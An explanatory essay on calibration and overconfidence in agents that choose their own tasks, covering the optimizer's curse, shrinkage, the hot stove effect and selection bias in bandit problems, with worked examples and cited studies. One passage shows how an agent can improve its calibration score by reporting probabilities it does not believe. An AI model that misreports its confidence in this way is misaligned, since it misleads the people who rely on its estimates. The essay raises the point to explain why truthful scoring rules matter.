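# Why self-chosen experience often fails to fix an agent's overconfidence

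## What it means for an agent that picks its tasks to be calibrated

An agent that chooses its own work has to judge beforehand how likely it is to succeed. A builder does this when deciding which contracts to bid for, and so does a software agent, a program built on a language model that carries out multi-step jobs with little supervision. The judgement may be vague, or it may be a number, such as a 70% chance of success. Anyone with a record of results can check the numbers. The agent is calibrated if about 70% of the tasks it gave a 70% chance succeed, and likewise for its other estimates. Weather services have checked rain forecasts in much the same way since at least 1950.

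A weather forecaster finds out whether it rained, no matter what the forecast was. But an agent that picks its tasks usually doesn't find out whether it would have succeeded at the ones it turned down, so its record covers only the tasks it was confident enough to try.

### The loop

Learning from self-chosen tasks runs through six steps, over and over.

1. A task arrives: a contract, a patient, a bug to fix.
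2. The agent estimates its chance of success. This estimate, made before any work, is its *confidence*.
3. It accepts or declines. The simplest rule is to accept whenever confidence exceeds a fixed level, the *acceptance threshold*.
4. If it accepted, it attempts the task and sees whether it succeeded. If it declined, it sees nothing.
5. It explains the outcome. A failure may point to a lack of skill, but also to bad luck or to muddled instructions.
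6. It updates its beliefs about what it can do, and the next task arrives.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) built almost exactly this loop in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*. They offered language models nine programming contracts in a row. For each one, the model stated its probability of success, then accepted or declined. It earned $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure, and it learned the result only if it had accepted. The model could still see earlier contracts, along with its own code and results, so it had a record to explain and update on.

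The loop departs from the usual picture of learning from experience at step 4. Feedback is *selective* when the agent sees outcomes only for the tasks it attempted, and *full* when it also learns how the declined tasks would have turned out. Several fields have their own name for selective feedback. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards are unknown, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) uses "bandit feedback" for the case where the player observes only the chosen option's reward. Learning theorists call it apple tasting, since the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to eat it. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, give the example of hiring, where a company learns far more about the candidates it interviews than about those whose applications it only reads. Researchers use the term selective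 labels when the decisions concern pre-trial release or medical diagnosis. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard statistical corrections for a biased sample often fail in such settings, even when no relevant factor is missing from the data.

Suppose a stall has ten varieties of apple, with ten apples of each, and at most one variety is good. A shopper has to call every apple good or bad, and eats the ones they call good. With full feedback, the shopper finds out whether each call was right. They can call every apple bad until they are corrected, and will make at most one mistake, because the first misjudged apple reveals the good variety. With selective feedback, the shopper learns nothing from calling an apple bad. They can eat one of each variety, which may mean eating ten bad apples,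 or reject every apple and perhaps waste ten good ones without ever knowing. Devale and colleagues prove that for some classes of problem the number of mistakes must grow roughly with the square root of the number of items, even if the learner chooses the order in which to judge them.

However, selective feedback does not always harm judgement. *Constructivist Coding*, an experimental study of human decisions, found that people who learned from selective and biased feedback performed no worse as a result. They reconstructed their experience from what they already knew about the task rather than simply storing the outcomes they saw, which suggests that step 5 can correct a biased record as well as distort it.

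### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

An agent is *calibrated* if, for every probability *p*, the tasks it gives a probability *p* of success do succeed with probability *p*. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hundred predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct.

*Overconfidence* is a coarser notion, defined as average confidence on a specified set of tasks minus the success rate on the same set. Barkan and colleagues measure it this way, as do Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*.

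*Discrimination* is the extent to which an agent gives higher confidence to the tasks it will succeed at than to the ones it will fail. It depends only on the order of the confidence values. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ordering.

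Suppose three agents of equal skill look at the same ten tasks, and each agent would succeed at the same five.

| Task | Result if attempted | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | success | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | success | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| 4 | success | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| 5 | failure | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 6 | success | 50% | 90% | 20% |
| 7 | failure | 50% | 80% | 20% |
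| 8 | failure | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 9 | failure | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | failure | 50% | 80% | 20% |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help it choose between tasks (AUROC 0.5). Agent B orders the tasks perfectly (AUROC 1) but is overconfident by 35 points, with an average confidence of 85% and a success rate of 50%. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes a quiz taker much like B, who gives 90% confidence to each answer she gets right and 80% to each she gets wrong, and scores 60%. Agent C is calibrated, since it succeeds at four of the five tasks it rates at 80% and one of the five it rates at 20%. It also discriminates fairly well. Of the 25 pairs of a success and a failure, it orders 16 correctly, ties 8 and reverses 1, for an AUROC of 0.8.

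Researchers often sum up miscalibration in a single figure, the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the tasks into bins by confidence, find the absolute gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of tasks. Agent B has a gap of 10 points in its 90% bin and 80 points in its 80% bin, so its ECE is 45 points. Its overconfidence is only 35 points because B was slightly *under*confident about the tasks it put at 90%, and errors of opposite sign cancel when overconfidence is calculated.

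An agent can therefore stop being overconfident and still be poorly calibrated. Subtracting 35 points from each of B's estimates leaves 55% and 45%. This removes the overconfidence and keeps AUROC at 1, but the tasks at 55% always succeed and those at 45% always fail, so the ECE is still 45 points. Kaddour and colleagues saw a nearly uniform shift when they told a coding model to look for bugs before judging a finished piece of code. Its estimates fell by about 11 points where the code worked and 12 where it did not, so the model became less overconfident but no better at telling working code from broken code.

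Ten tasks are far too few to establish calibration in practice. An agent with a true 80% chance of success on each of five independent tasks will succeed at exactly four of them only 41% of the time. Fleming and Lau warn that AUROC varies with performance on the task, so the same person looks more discerning on easy material than on hard material.

### Overestimating, overplacing and being too sure

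*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that psychologists have called overconfidence. A student who thinks he got five quiz answers right, when he got three, *overestimates* his performance. A student who thinks she got the best score in the class, when half the class beat her, *overplaces* herself. People show *overprecision* when they are too sure that their answers are accurate. For example, when people give ranges they are 90% sure of for quantities such as the length of the Nile, those ranges usually contain the true answer less than half the time.

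These errors can run in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own score while expecting to do worse than others. In one experiment that Moore and Healy cite, students gave themselves an average 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. From here on, overconfidence means overestimating one's own probability of success. The errors are not always distinct. For a single question with a right and a wrong answer, overestimating one's chance of success is the same mistake as being too sure of one's answer.

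People can overestimate their performance without being vain. In Moore and Healy's model, a quiz taker estimates her score by combining what she expected beforehand with an imperfect sense of how the quiz went. Say she expected to get five out of ten right, feels afterward that she got two, and sensibly settles on 3.5. If she did get two, she has overestimated her score by 1.5. On an unexpectedly easy quiz, the same reasoning would make her underestimate it. Whether an agent is overconfident therefore depends partly on which tasks it attempts, and an agent that picks its own tasks controls this.

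### Offered, attempted and declined tasks

Calibration can be measured on all the tasks an agent is offered, on those it attempts, or on those it declines, and the results may differ. Agent A is calibrated on its ten offered tasks, but it gives each a 50% chance of success, so it has to choose among them on some other basis. Suppose it prefers novel tasks, which are tasks 6 to 10. It attempts those five and succeeds at one, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points on the tasks it attempts. It would have succeeded at four of the five it declined, so it is underconfident by 30 points on those.

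The opposite pattern is harder to notice. Suppose an agent attempts five tasks, giving itself an 80% chance of success on each, and succeeds at four. It declines five others, giving itself a 40% chance on each, but would have failed them all. Its confidence matches its results on the tasks it attempted, but across all ten it is overconfident by an average of 20 points.

If the agent is calibrated at every level and its confidence alone settles the choice, none of this arises: when tasks at 80% succeed 80% of the time and the agent takes all of them, its attempted tasks at 80% do so as well. Trouble starts when the decision draws on something that the confidence leaves out, or when the agent gets its numbers right only on average. (Even unbiased estimates tend to be too high for whichever option looks best, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.)

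Selection does not always make calibration worse. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) defines calibration on accepted cases alone. For example, among patients for whom a system agrees to estimate lung cancer risk, 70% of those given a risk of 70% should go on to develop the disease. The paper proves that, for any fixed predictor and any share of cases it must accept, some rule for selecting cases leaves the calibration error on them no larger than the error over all cases. Finding such a rule requires knowing outcomes. An experimenter can get those for every task, as Barkan and colleagues did for contracts that the models declined, but the agent can check only the tasks it attempted.

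### Why the true probability is the best one to report

An agent can sometimes improve its ECE by reporting probabilities it doesn't believe. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) gives an example, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose an agent meets 100 tasks that amount to coin flips, honestly says 50% each time, and succeeds at 54, so its 50% bin is off by 4 points. It then meets a run of tasks that it knows it will fail. If it says 50% on eight of them, the bin holds 54 successes out of 108, and its error falls to zero. Other calibration measures had the same problem: according to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a miscalibrated forecaster could beat a truthful one on the measures known until then. For forecasts made one after another, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* proves that exact truthfulness conflicts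 with two basic requirements, roughly that a measure should pass correct forecasts and catch wrong ones.

The *Brier score* avoids the problem by scoring each forecast separately. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt weather forecasters to say anything other than what they believed. In its common form today it is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected score is

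*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)².

The agent's report doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second term is zero only when *c* = *p*. On a task with a true chance of 60%, saying 60% gives an expected score of 0.24 and saying 90% gives 0.33. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with unwarranted certainties "is fooling nobody but himself". *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses the same identity to justify training agents on a Brier reward.

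The score also rewards discrimination. Brier worked through ten actual forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. On his original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, the forecaster scored 0.19, while saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42. In the table above, which uses the modern scale, agent A scores 0.25 and agent C 0.16. Agent B comes last with 0.325, despite its perfect ordering. Fleming and Lau break the score into the unavoidable variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for sorting successes and failures into different confidence levels. B's credit is 0.25, the largest possible, but its penalty is 0.325.

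### What inflated confidence costs

When an agent chooses its own tasks, a wrong estimate of its chance of success does harm if it changes which tasks the agent accepts. Suppose a success gains 1 point and a failure loses 1. An attempt with a true chance of success *p* is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 50%, the break-even acceptance threshold. With other stakes, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If a failure loses three times what a success gains, the agent should accept only tasks with a chance of success above 75%.

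With even stakes again, an agent that gives a task a 60% chance when the true chance is 40% expects to gain 0.2 by accepting, but loses 0.2 on average. An agent that gives a task a 90% chance when the true chance is 70% is overconfident by the same amount, but its error does no harm because it would have accepted the task anyway. Agent C accepts tasks 1 to 5 and comes out 3 ahead. Agent B accepts all ten and breaks even, though it would have picked exactly the right five if each of its probabilities had been 35 points lower. The contracts in Barkan and colleagues' study also had even stakes, and the models chose roughly sensibly given the probabilities they stated, so their poor decisions came from errors in those probabilities.

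Underconfidence can go unnoticed below the threshold for attempting a task, because an agent sees no outcome from a task it wrongly declines. Overconfidence should be much easier to correct, even with feedback only from chosen tasks, because the agent attempts the tasks where it has overrated its chances and sees that it fails more often than it expected, along with the losses that follow. Some agents do correct themselves this way. Why do so many others stay overconfident after repeated attempts, and at which step is the correction lost?

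## How choosing by estimate produces overconfidence

Overconfidence arises partly at step 3 of the loop, where the agent decides what to attempt. An agent whose estimates are too high as often as they are too low can still be overconfident about the tasks it takes on, because the tasks it overrates are the most likely to look worth attempting.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Its simplest case has three options, each truly worth zero. The decision-maker doesn't know this and estimates each option separately. The errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so each estimate is right on average. The decision-maker then picks the option with the highest estimate. All three estimates fall below zero only one time in eight, so the highest is usually positive, and it averages 0.85. Since the chosen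 option is worth zero, this is also the decision-maker's average disappointment.

The same thing happens when the estimates are probabilities. Suppose an agent looks at three tasks, each with a 50% chance of success, and its confidence in each is equally likely to be 40%, 50% or 60%. It attempts the task it is most confident about. In 19 of the 27 possible combinations, at least one task gets 60%, so the agent's confidence in the task it attempts averages almost 57%, but it succeeds only half the time. If it had ten tasks to choose from, its confidence in the one it attempts would average nearly 60%.

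The more options an agent chooses among, the more it tends to overestimate the one it picks. With 30 worthless options, the average overestimate is about twice the standard deviation of the estimates, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The overestimate also grows in direct proportion to the noise in the estimates. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the average overestimate as *σm*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the errors and *m* is the average value of the highest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. The same effect occurs when machine-learning developers test several models and keep the one with the best score.

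Disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options with true values one standard deviation apart, they originally reported an expected disappointment of 0.22. Their 2007 correction fixed an error in the simulation and raised the figure to 0.54. Disappointment is that large even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When the options are three standard deviations apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 98% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.07.

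An agent that chooses this way also favors the tasks it understands least. Imagine ten equally good tasks, one of which the agent can value exactly, while its estimates of the other nine are noisy. It will choose the one it understands only if it underestimates all nine of the others, which happens about once in 500 times. (Arbuzov makes this calculation for ten bidders, one of whom knows what the item is worth.)

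### Accepting or declining one task at a time

An agent can have this problem even if it considers one task at a time and only accepts or declines it. Suppose the true values of the tasks follow a standard normal distribution, so the average task is worth zero and half are worth doing. The agent's estimate is the true value plus an independent standard normal error, and it accepts every task with a positive estimate.

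| Tasks | Average estimate | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All offered | 0 | 0 |
| Accepted | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| Declined | −1.13 | −0.56 |

The true values and the errors each have a variance of 1, so the estimates have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The positive half of a normal distribution centered on zero has an average of √(2/π) standard deviations, so the estimates for accepted tasks average √2 × √(2/π), or about 1.13. True value and error contribute equally to this average, so the agent overestimates the tasks it accepts by about 0.56 on average. Its estimates are still unbiased over all the offered tasks, because on average it underestimates the ones it declines. A quarter of the accepted tasks have a true value below zero.

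Taking more tasks doesn't make these errors cancel out. An agent that is offered 100 tasks will accept about 50 and expect to gain 56 points from them, but gain only 28. In a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman discusses this kind of case, with many separate two-way decisions. He points out that the mistake is to treat the sum of the estimates as a forecast, and that the decisions themselves aren't bad.

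The decisions in the example are as good as they can be, but only because the acceptance threshold happens to equal the value of the average task, which is zero. Tasks with positive estimates are therefore worth more than zero on average, and tasks with negative estimates less. If each attempt also carries a 1-point penalty, an agent that treats its estimates as accurate will accept every task it estimates above 1. These tasks have an average estimate of 1.83 but an average true value of 0.92, so the agent expects to gain 0.83 points per attempt and instead loses 0.08, which is worse than declining every task.

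### Shrinking the estimates

Halving every estimate solves the problem in this example. A task that the agent puts at 2 might really be worth 2, or it might be worth 1 and overestimated by 1. True values and errors have the same distribution here, so on average each accounts for half of the estimate, and the agent's best guess should be 1. After halving, the estimates of the accepted tasks average 0.56, which matches their average true value. If the agent loses 1 point for each attempt, it now accepts only the 8% of tasks that it originally put above 2, and it gains an average of 0.32 points on each after that deduction.

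Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, and it follows from Bayes' rule. The agent starts with a *prior*, a belief about how task values are distributed before it looks at any particular task. If the average task is worth *a* and the agent's raw estimate is *v*, the adjusted estimate is

*a* + *r*(*v* − *a*), where *r* = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

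The fraction *r* is the *reliability* of the estimates. It is ½ in the example and would be close to 1 for an agent that rarely made errors. In Smith and Winkler's case of three worthless options, the true values don't vary, so *r* is 0 and the agent should ignore its estimates. Smith and Winkler call the approach "disciplined skepticism".

Shrinkage with a correct prior works however the agent uses its estimates to choose tasks. The raw estimates are unbiased in the sense that tasks truly worth 1 get an average estimate of 1. But the agent has to select tasks by their estimates, not their true values, and the tasks it estimates at 1 are worth only 0.5 on average. After shrinkage, tasks with any given estimate are worth that amount on average. The adjusted estimates are therefore right on average for any group of tasks the agent picks by estimate, whether it takes everything above zero or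 the best of thirty. It will still overestimate some of the tasks it attempts and underestimate others, but these errors cancel on average.

Shrinkage leaves the order of the estimates unchanged if they are all equally noisy and the agent has the same prior for every task. Otherwise it can change which option the agent should pick. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, which is exact. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but dice rolls shifted their labels up or down by as much as 19, and the highest label is 60. The box labeled 60 looks best because it had the luckiest roll, but it holds five fewer coins than the box labeled 50.

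The adjusted numbers still depend on a prior, which may itself be wrong. Suppose the agent in the example knows how reliable its estimates are, but thinks the average task is worth 1 when it is worth 0. Shrinkage then leaves every estimate 0.5 too high, and the agent accepts 76% of tasks rather than half. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, study online experiments at Meta, where analysts use the same data to select a change and to measure its effect. They warn that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so when there is selection, and they propose a method that depends on it less. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the right correction also depends on the decision-maker's aim. It separates three aims, including an accurate value for the selected option and low regret.

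### Agents that start from different beliefs

In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, Van den Steen (2004) drops the assumption, common in economics, that rational people share a prior and disagree only because they have seen different evidence. His agents reason correctly from what they believe, but they start with different beliefs about which actions are likely to succeed. Each agent chooses the action it thinks most likely to work, so it is more likely to choose one whose chances it has overestimated than one whose chances it has underestimated.

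Overconfidence grows with the number of options an agent chooses from. Suppose every action has a 50% chance of success, and agents' estimates of that chance are independent and spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If only one action is available, agents' confidence in it averages 50%, which is correct. If they choose the action they rate highest, their confidence in it averages 67% with two options, 75% with three, and 91% with ten.

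Shrinkage can't correct these agents' overconfidence, because they have already applied Bayes' rule. Their adjusted estimates are wrong because their priors are wrong, and an agent cannot tell that its own prior is one of the mistaken ones. Van den Steen derives several other familiar biases from the same mechanism, including that people tend to expect to outperform others and to blame failure on outside factors. An earlier working paper, *Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002), also shows how such biases hinder learning.

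Even collecting more information may not help. Van den Steen (2011), in *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents*, shows that agents give too much weight to sources whose precision they overestimate and too little to those they underrate. For example, an agent might have two equally good sources, each with an error variance of 1 and therefore a precision of 1 (precision is one divided by the variance). The agent believes that the first has a precision of 1.5 and the second 0.5, which is right on average. It gives the first source three times the weight of the second and expects its combined estimate to have an error variance of 0.5, but the actual variance is 0.625. Van den Steen finds that this overestimate of precision tends to grow as agents get more data.

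### What people do

Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova (2018), in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, ran four studies with students and managers and found that they did not make the correction, though in principle people could do so without knowing the mathematics. In one study, described in *Curb Your Enthusiasm* (Tuck School of Business), participants saw listing sheets for recently sold houses, chose the house they thought had sold for the highest price, and then estimated that price. Their estimates were significantly too high compared with those that participants made for single houses assigned to them at random. This comparison shows that people weren't simply bad at valuing houses or optimistic about house prices in general.

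In a further study, participants estimated house prices before choosing among the houses. They had already overestimated the houses they went on to pick, as selection predicts. This cannot be explained by people talking up an option after choosing it to feel better about the decision. The overestimates were also larger when the true values were close together, when participants were more uncertain about them, and when there were more alternatives, all of which match the optimizer's curse.

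In *From Noise to Bias*, Feiler and Tong (2022) found the same pattern in five experiments on forecasting demand for new products. People's forecasts were unbiased for products considered in isolation but too high for the products they selected. Feiler and Tong attribute this to people interpreting noisy information in a noisy way and then using the result directly as their forecast, without allowing for its uncertainty. This can be expensive. In an example from Tuck School of Business, a manager expects five products to sell between 35,000 and 58,000 units. She sensibly launches the one with the highest forecast, but then plans production, financing and marketing around 58,000 sales. Feiler advises people to "pick the one that looks best, then curb your expectations for it."

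### Confidence that grows during the decision

In these accounts, the agent interprets its information without favoring any option, and the bias comes from selection alone. *When deciding creates overconfidence* (Boyle, Russo and Kim, 2025) describes a different process, in which a person leaning toward one option interprets new information as supporting it. This makes them more confident, so they distort the next piece of information even more.

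They tested this on 68 people from entrepreneur networks in South Korea and the United States. Each participant read an introduction to a hypothetical venture, either a laundry additive or a laminate for wooden furniture. They then read four more items about distribution, market size, production and promotion. The researchers had written and pretested these items to favor neither accepting nor rejecting the venture. After each item, participants rated how attractive it made the venture and estimated the chance that they would commit to it.

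On average, participants read the neutral items as favoring whichever decision they were already leaning toward. The distortion was 35% of the maximum possible. Their confidence in that decision rose from 31 to 53, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 100 means certainty. Among the 44 participants whose final choice was clear and consistent, confidence rose from 41 to 84 for those who accepted and from 38 to 80 for those who rejected. Participants were also unaware of their bias, since how biased they thought they had been was essentially uncorrelated with how much they had distorted the information.

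One limit of the experiment is that the ventures were hypothetical, so nobody could compare participants' confidence with a success rate. The evidence for overconfidence is that their confidence rose without good reason. Participants who distorted more also gained more confidence, but this is a correlation between people, and the researchers did not vary distortion directly. They also excluded 31 participants, 12 of them for already being certain after reading the introduction.

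An agent that selects by noisy estimates is also too negative about what it declines, so both this account and the optimizer's curse can explain the false confidence of people who rejected the ventures. A better way to distinguish them is to see how estimates change when more information arrives before the decision. If an option leads only because of a lucky error, new and unbiased evidence about it should lower the estimate on average, and neutral evidence gives no reason to raise it. Boyle and colleagues' participants became more confident instead. The remedies also differ. Shrinkage corrects for noise, but a person who distorts information while deciding may do better to see all of it at once, or to decide with someone who prefers another option. Boyle and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which both approaches reduced distortion. The two problems can occur together if a person first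 leans toward an option because they overrated it and then interprets everything else in its favor.

### Why the error returns with each new batch of tasks

Whether experience removes the optimizer's curse depends on whether the agent's next task is repeated or fresh. A *repeated* task is one the agent has already attempted, so it can use the result to improve its inflated estimate. A *fresh* task, such as a new contract or a new bug, is one the agent has no results for, so it comes with a new estimate and a new error. When the agent chooses among fresh tasks, it again tends to accept the ones it has overrated, and correcting its estimates of past tasks doesn't prevent this.

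To do better on new tasks, the agent has to learn about its own estimating, but correcting for its average shortfall only partly works. Suppose the agent in the accept-or-decline example notices that its accepted tasks fall short of their estimates by 0.56 on average, and subtracts 0.56 from every later estimate. It now accepts only tasks whose original estimates were above 0.56. Its corrected estimates for these tasks average 0.95, but the tasks are worth 0.76 on average, so a gap of 0.19 remains. This is because the agent now selects tasks by their corrected estimates, which still contain the same errors.

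If the agent keeps subtracting whatever gap it finds, the gap closes once the total deduction reaches 0.87. Its estimates are then right on average for the tasks it attempts, but it accepts only 27% of the tasks it is offered, when it should accept half, and gains 23 points per 100 offers instead of 28. It should have learned how reliable its estimates are. Tasks it puts at 2 are worth about 1, and tasks it puts at 1 are worth about a half, so halving its estimates would close the gap without making it turn down more good tasks.

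In this example, an agent that kept records would typically need about nine outcomes, or 18 offers, to detect that its estimates were too high, provided that it observed the value of each attempted task exactly. Among accepted tasks, the difference between estimate and true value averages 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.83. The average of nine such differences has a standard error of about 0.28, so a gap of 0.56 is two standard errors from zero, a common rule of thumb for telling a real effect from chance. Detection would take longer if the agent saw only success or failure. By the same standard, an agent with 60% confidence and a 50% success rate would need about 100 attempts.

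A busy agent can make 100 attempts fairly quickly. The optimizer's curse explains why overconfidence appears in each batch of new tasks, but it can't by itself explain why an agent would stay overconfident for years. Such an agent must also be failing to compare its earlier estimates with its results, or blaming poor results on something other than its estimates, such as bad luck.

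## Repeating the same task: when errors correct themselves

The case for self-chosen experience is strongest when an agent repeats the same task, because the agent can compare its estimate with a growing record of results. This should correct its overconfidence about that task.

The standard setting for studying this is the *bandit problem*, named after "one-armed bandits", or slot machines. The agent sees the reward from only the option it picks, and each option's average reward stays fixed. If the options are tasks that succeed or fail, the average reward is the success rate.

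Suppose an agent can repeat either of two jobs. It knows from long experience that job B succeeds 60% of the time. It believes job A succeeds 80% of the time, about as firmly as if it had seen eight successes in ten attempts, but the true rate is 50%. So it chooses job A. Say half of its next 20 attempts succeed. Counting the imagined ten, its record is now 18 successes in 30 attempts, or 60%. After one more failure, its estimate falls to about 58% and it switches to job B, whose success rate it judges correctly. Its overestimate of job A has shrunk from 30 percentage points to about 8.

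With the opposite error, job A succeeds 80% of the time but the agent puts it at 50%. The agent starts with job B and stays there. The mistake is just as large as before, but the agent never gets any evidence against it.

The same holds for any number of options. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models customers who choose between two products after reading earlier reviews. It notes that estimates of an option converge on its true average if people keep choosing it forever. Otherwise, people eventually stop getting new information about it. An agent in a bandit problem can therefore stay wrong about the options it has given up, but not about those it keeps choosing. This assumes that success rates stay fixed and that the agent counts its results honestly.

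### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March described this asymmetry in 2001 and called it the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat who sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) gives the example of a diner who happens to get a good meal at a mediocre restaurant, goes back, and finds out what it is usually like. A diner who gets a bad meal at a good restaurant doesn't return, and so doesn't find out that it is usually better.

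This can happen even if the agent only tries an option less often after a bad start, rather than avoiding it completely. A firm might, for example, hire fewer graduates from a university whose earlier graduates disappointed it. Denrell (2020) gives a simple example in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. A learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then draws ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The learner's final belief is the plain average of all the draws.

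| First two draws | Average after two draws | Average after all draws |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (half of learners) | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Negative (half of learners) | −0.56 | −0.38 |
| All learners | 0 | −0.14 |

The later draws average zero, so they only dilute the first two. After a lucky start, ten more draws reduce the initial average to a sixth of its size, because the first two draws are now two out of twelve. After an unlucky start, one more draw reduces it only to two-thirds. The average belief across all learners is −0.141, although the truth is 0, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative belief. If the standard deviation is 5 instead of 1, the average belief is −0.705.

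Denrell proves that the bias is negative for any distribution of payoffs, provided that learners take a larger second sample when the first one looks better. The bias is also negative for learners who give extra weight to recent results. It fades if the learner keeps sampling for long enough.

The bias changes sign if the learner samples *more* after a bad start. With the two sample sizes swapped, the average belief in the example becomes +0.141. Many sensible people practice this way, which can make them overconfident. A student who drills the topics that went badly and skips those that went well will correct unlucky results but keep lucky ones. The hot stove effect protects an agent from overconfidence only if the agent returns to what went well.

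### What happens to a Bayesian learner

Bayes' rule, unlike plain averaging, accounts for how much data an estimate rests on, and Denrell shows that a learner who uses it escapes the bias in one sense. Suppose many learners each face an option whose true value is drawn from a known distribution with an average of *m*, and each uses that distribution as its prior. Their final beliefs will also average *m*, no matter how they choose the size of the second sample. This is because a rational learner's best guess about its future belief is its present belief, which already takes into account any change it could foresee.

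Even so, most of these learners end up with a belief below *m*. Denrell simulated the same policy of two draws followed by ten or one, with true values that varied around 0 with a variance of 1. When the payoffs also had a variance of 1, 53.4% of learners finished with a negative belief, and when the payoffs had a variance of 5, 57.7% did. Every learner knew that only half of the options had values below zero. The averages still balance because the negative beliefs rest on little data and so stay close to the prior, while the positive ones are fewer but further from it.

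Denrell describes this as most learners underestimating, but the comparison is with the average option. Each learner in this example is as likely to overestimate the true value of its *own* option as to underestimate it, because a correct Bayesian belief about a normally distributed quantity is centered on that quantity's median. So a Bayesian with the right prior isn't biased about its own task. The hot stove effect makes such learners pessimistic only in the sense that more of them estimate below the average option's value than above it.

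### When choosing lowers an estimate and when it raises it

For agents that rely on plain averages, the direction of the bias depends on what they choose. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2018), Nie, Tian and colleagues proved that under a broad class of selection rules that favor options with good results, the average for every option is too low. In *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019), Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo called this conclusion misleading for practitioners, because it applies only when both the option and the time of examining it are fixed in advance.

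A simple example from Nie and colleagues shows the downward bias. An agent attempts two tasks once each, then uses its third attempt on the one that went better, or on the first task if they tied. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 50% on both tasks. In a quarter of cases, it fails the first task and succeeds at the second, so it doesn't retry the first task and its recorded success rate there stays at 0%. In the other three-quarters, it attempts the first task again, and its recorded rate averages 75% if the first attempt succeeded and 25% if it failed. Across all cases, the recorded rate for the first task averages 43.75%, which is 6.25 percentage points below the true rate.

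Shin and colleagues give a formula that covers any such rule. Let *μ* be an option's true average, *M* the average the agent has observed, and *N* the number of times it tried the option. Then

average of *M* − *μ* = −Cov(*M*, *N*) / average of *N*.

The covariance, Cov(*M*, *N*), is positive if the agent tends to have made more attempts when the observed average is high. The agent must decide whether to attempt the task before seeing the result, so each attempt it makes has an expected reward of *μ*, whatever rule it follows. The total reward, *M* × *N*, is therefore *μ* times the average of *N*, on average. The covariance is the average of *M* × *N* minus the product of the averages of *M* and *N*, and rearranging gives the formula. In the three-attempt example, the covariance is 0.109 and the agent tries the first task 1.75 times on average, which gives a bias of −0.0625, as before.

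Shin and colleagues use this to separate three decisions: which option to *sample* next, when to *stop*, and which option to *report* at the end. An agent that favors options with good results tries them more often, so the covariance is positive and the averages come out too low. An agent that stops once the results look good has made few attempts when its average is high, so the covariance is negative and the average comes out too high. Reporting the option with the highest average overstates that option's value, which is the optimizer's curse again.

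When the three occur together, the overall bias can go either way. Shin and colleagues work this out for lil'UCB, an algorithm for finding the best of several options. It samples promising options more often, stops when one of them has had far more trials than the others, and reports that option. The upward effects outweigh the downward ones, so the average for the reported option is always too high. In their simulations, the overestimate was larger when the best option was further ahead of the rest, because the algorithm stopped sooner and had less data.

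Something similar can happen to a team that alternates between testing a new method and an old one and stops when the new one looks convincingly better. Shin and colleagues simulated such a test with a limit of 200 trials. On average, the estimates were too high for the new method and too low for the old one, even when the two were equally good.

### Practicing until the first success

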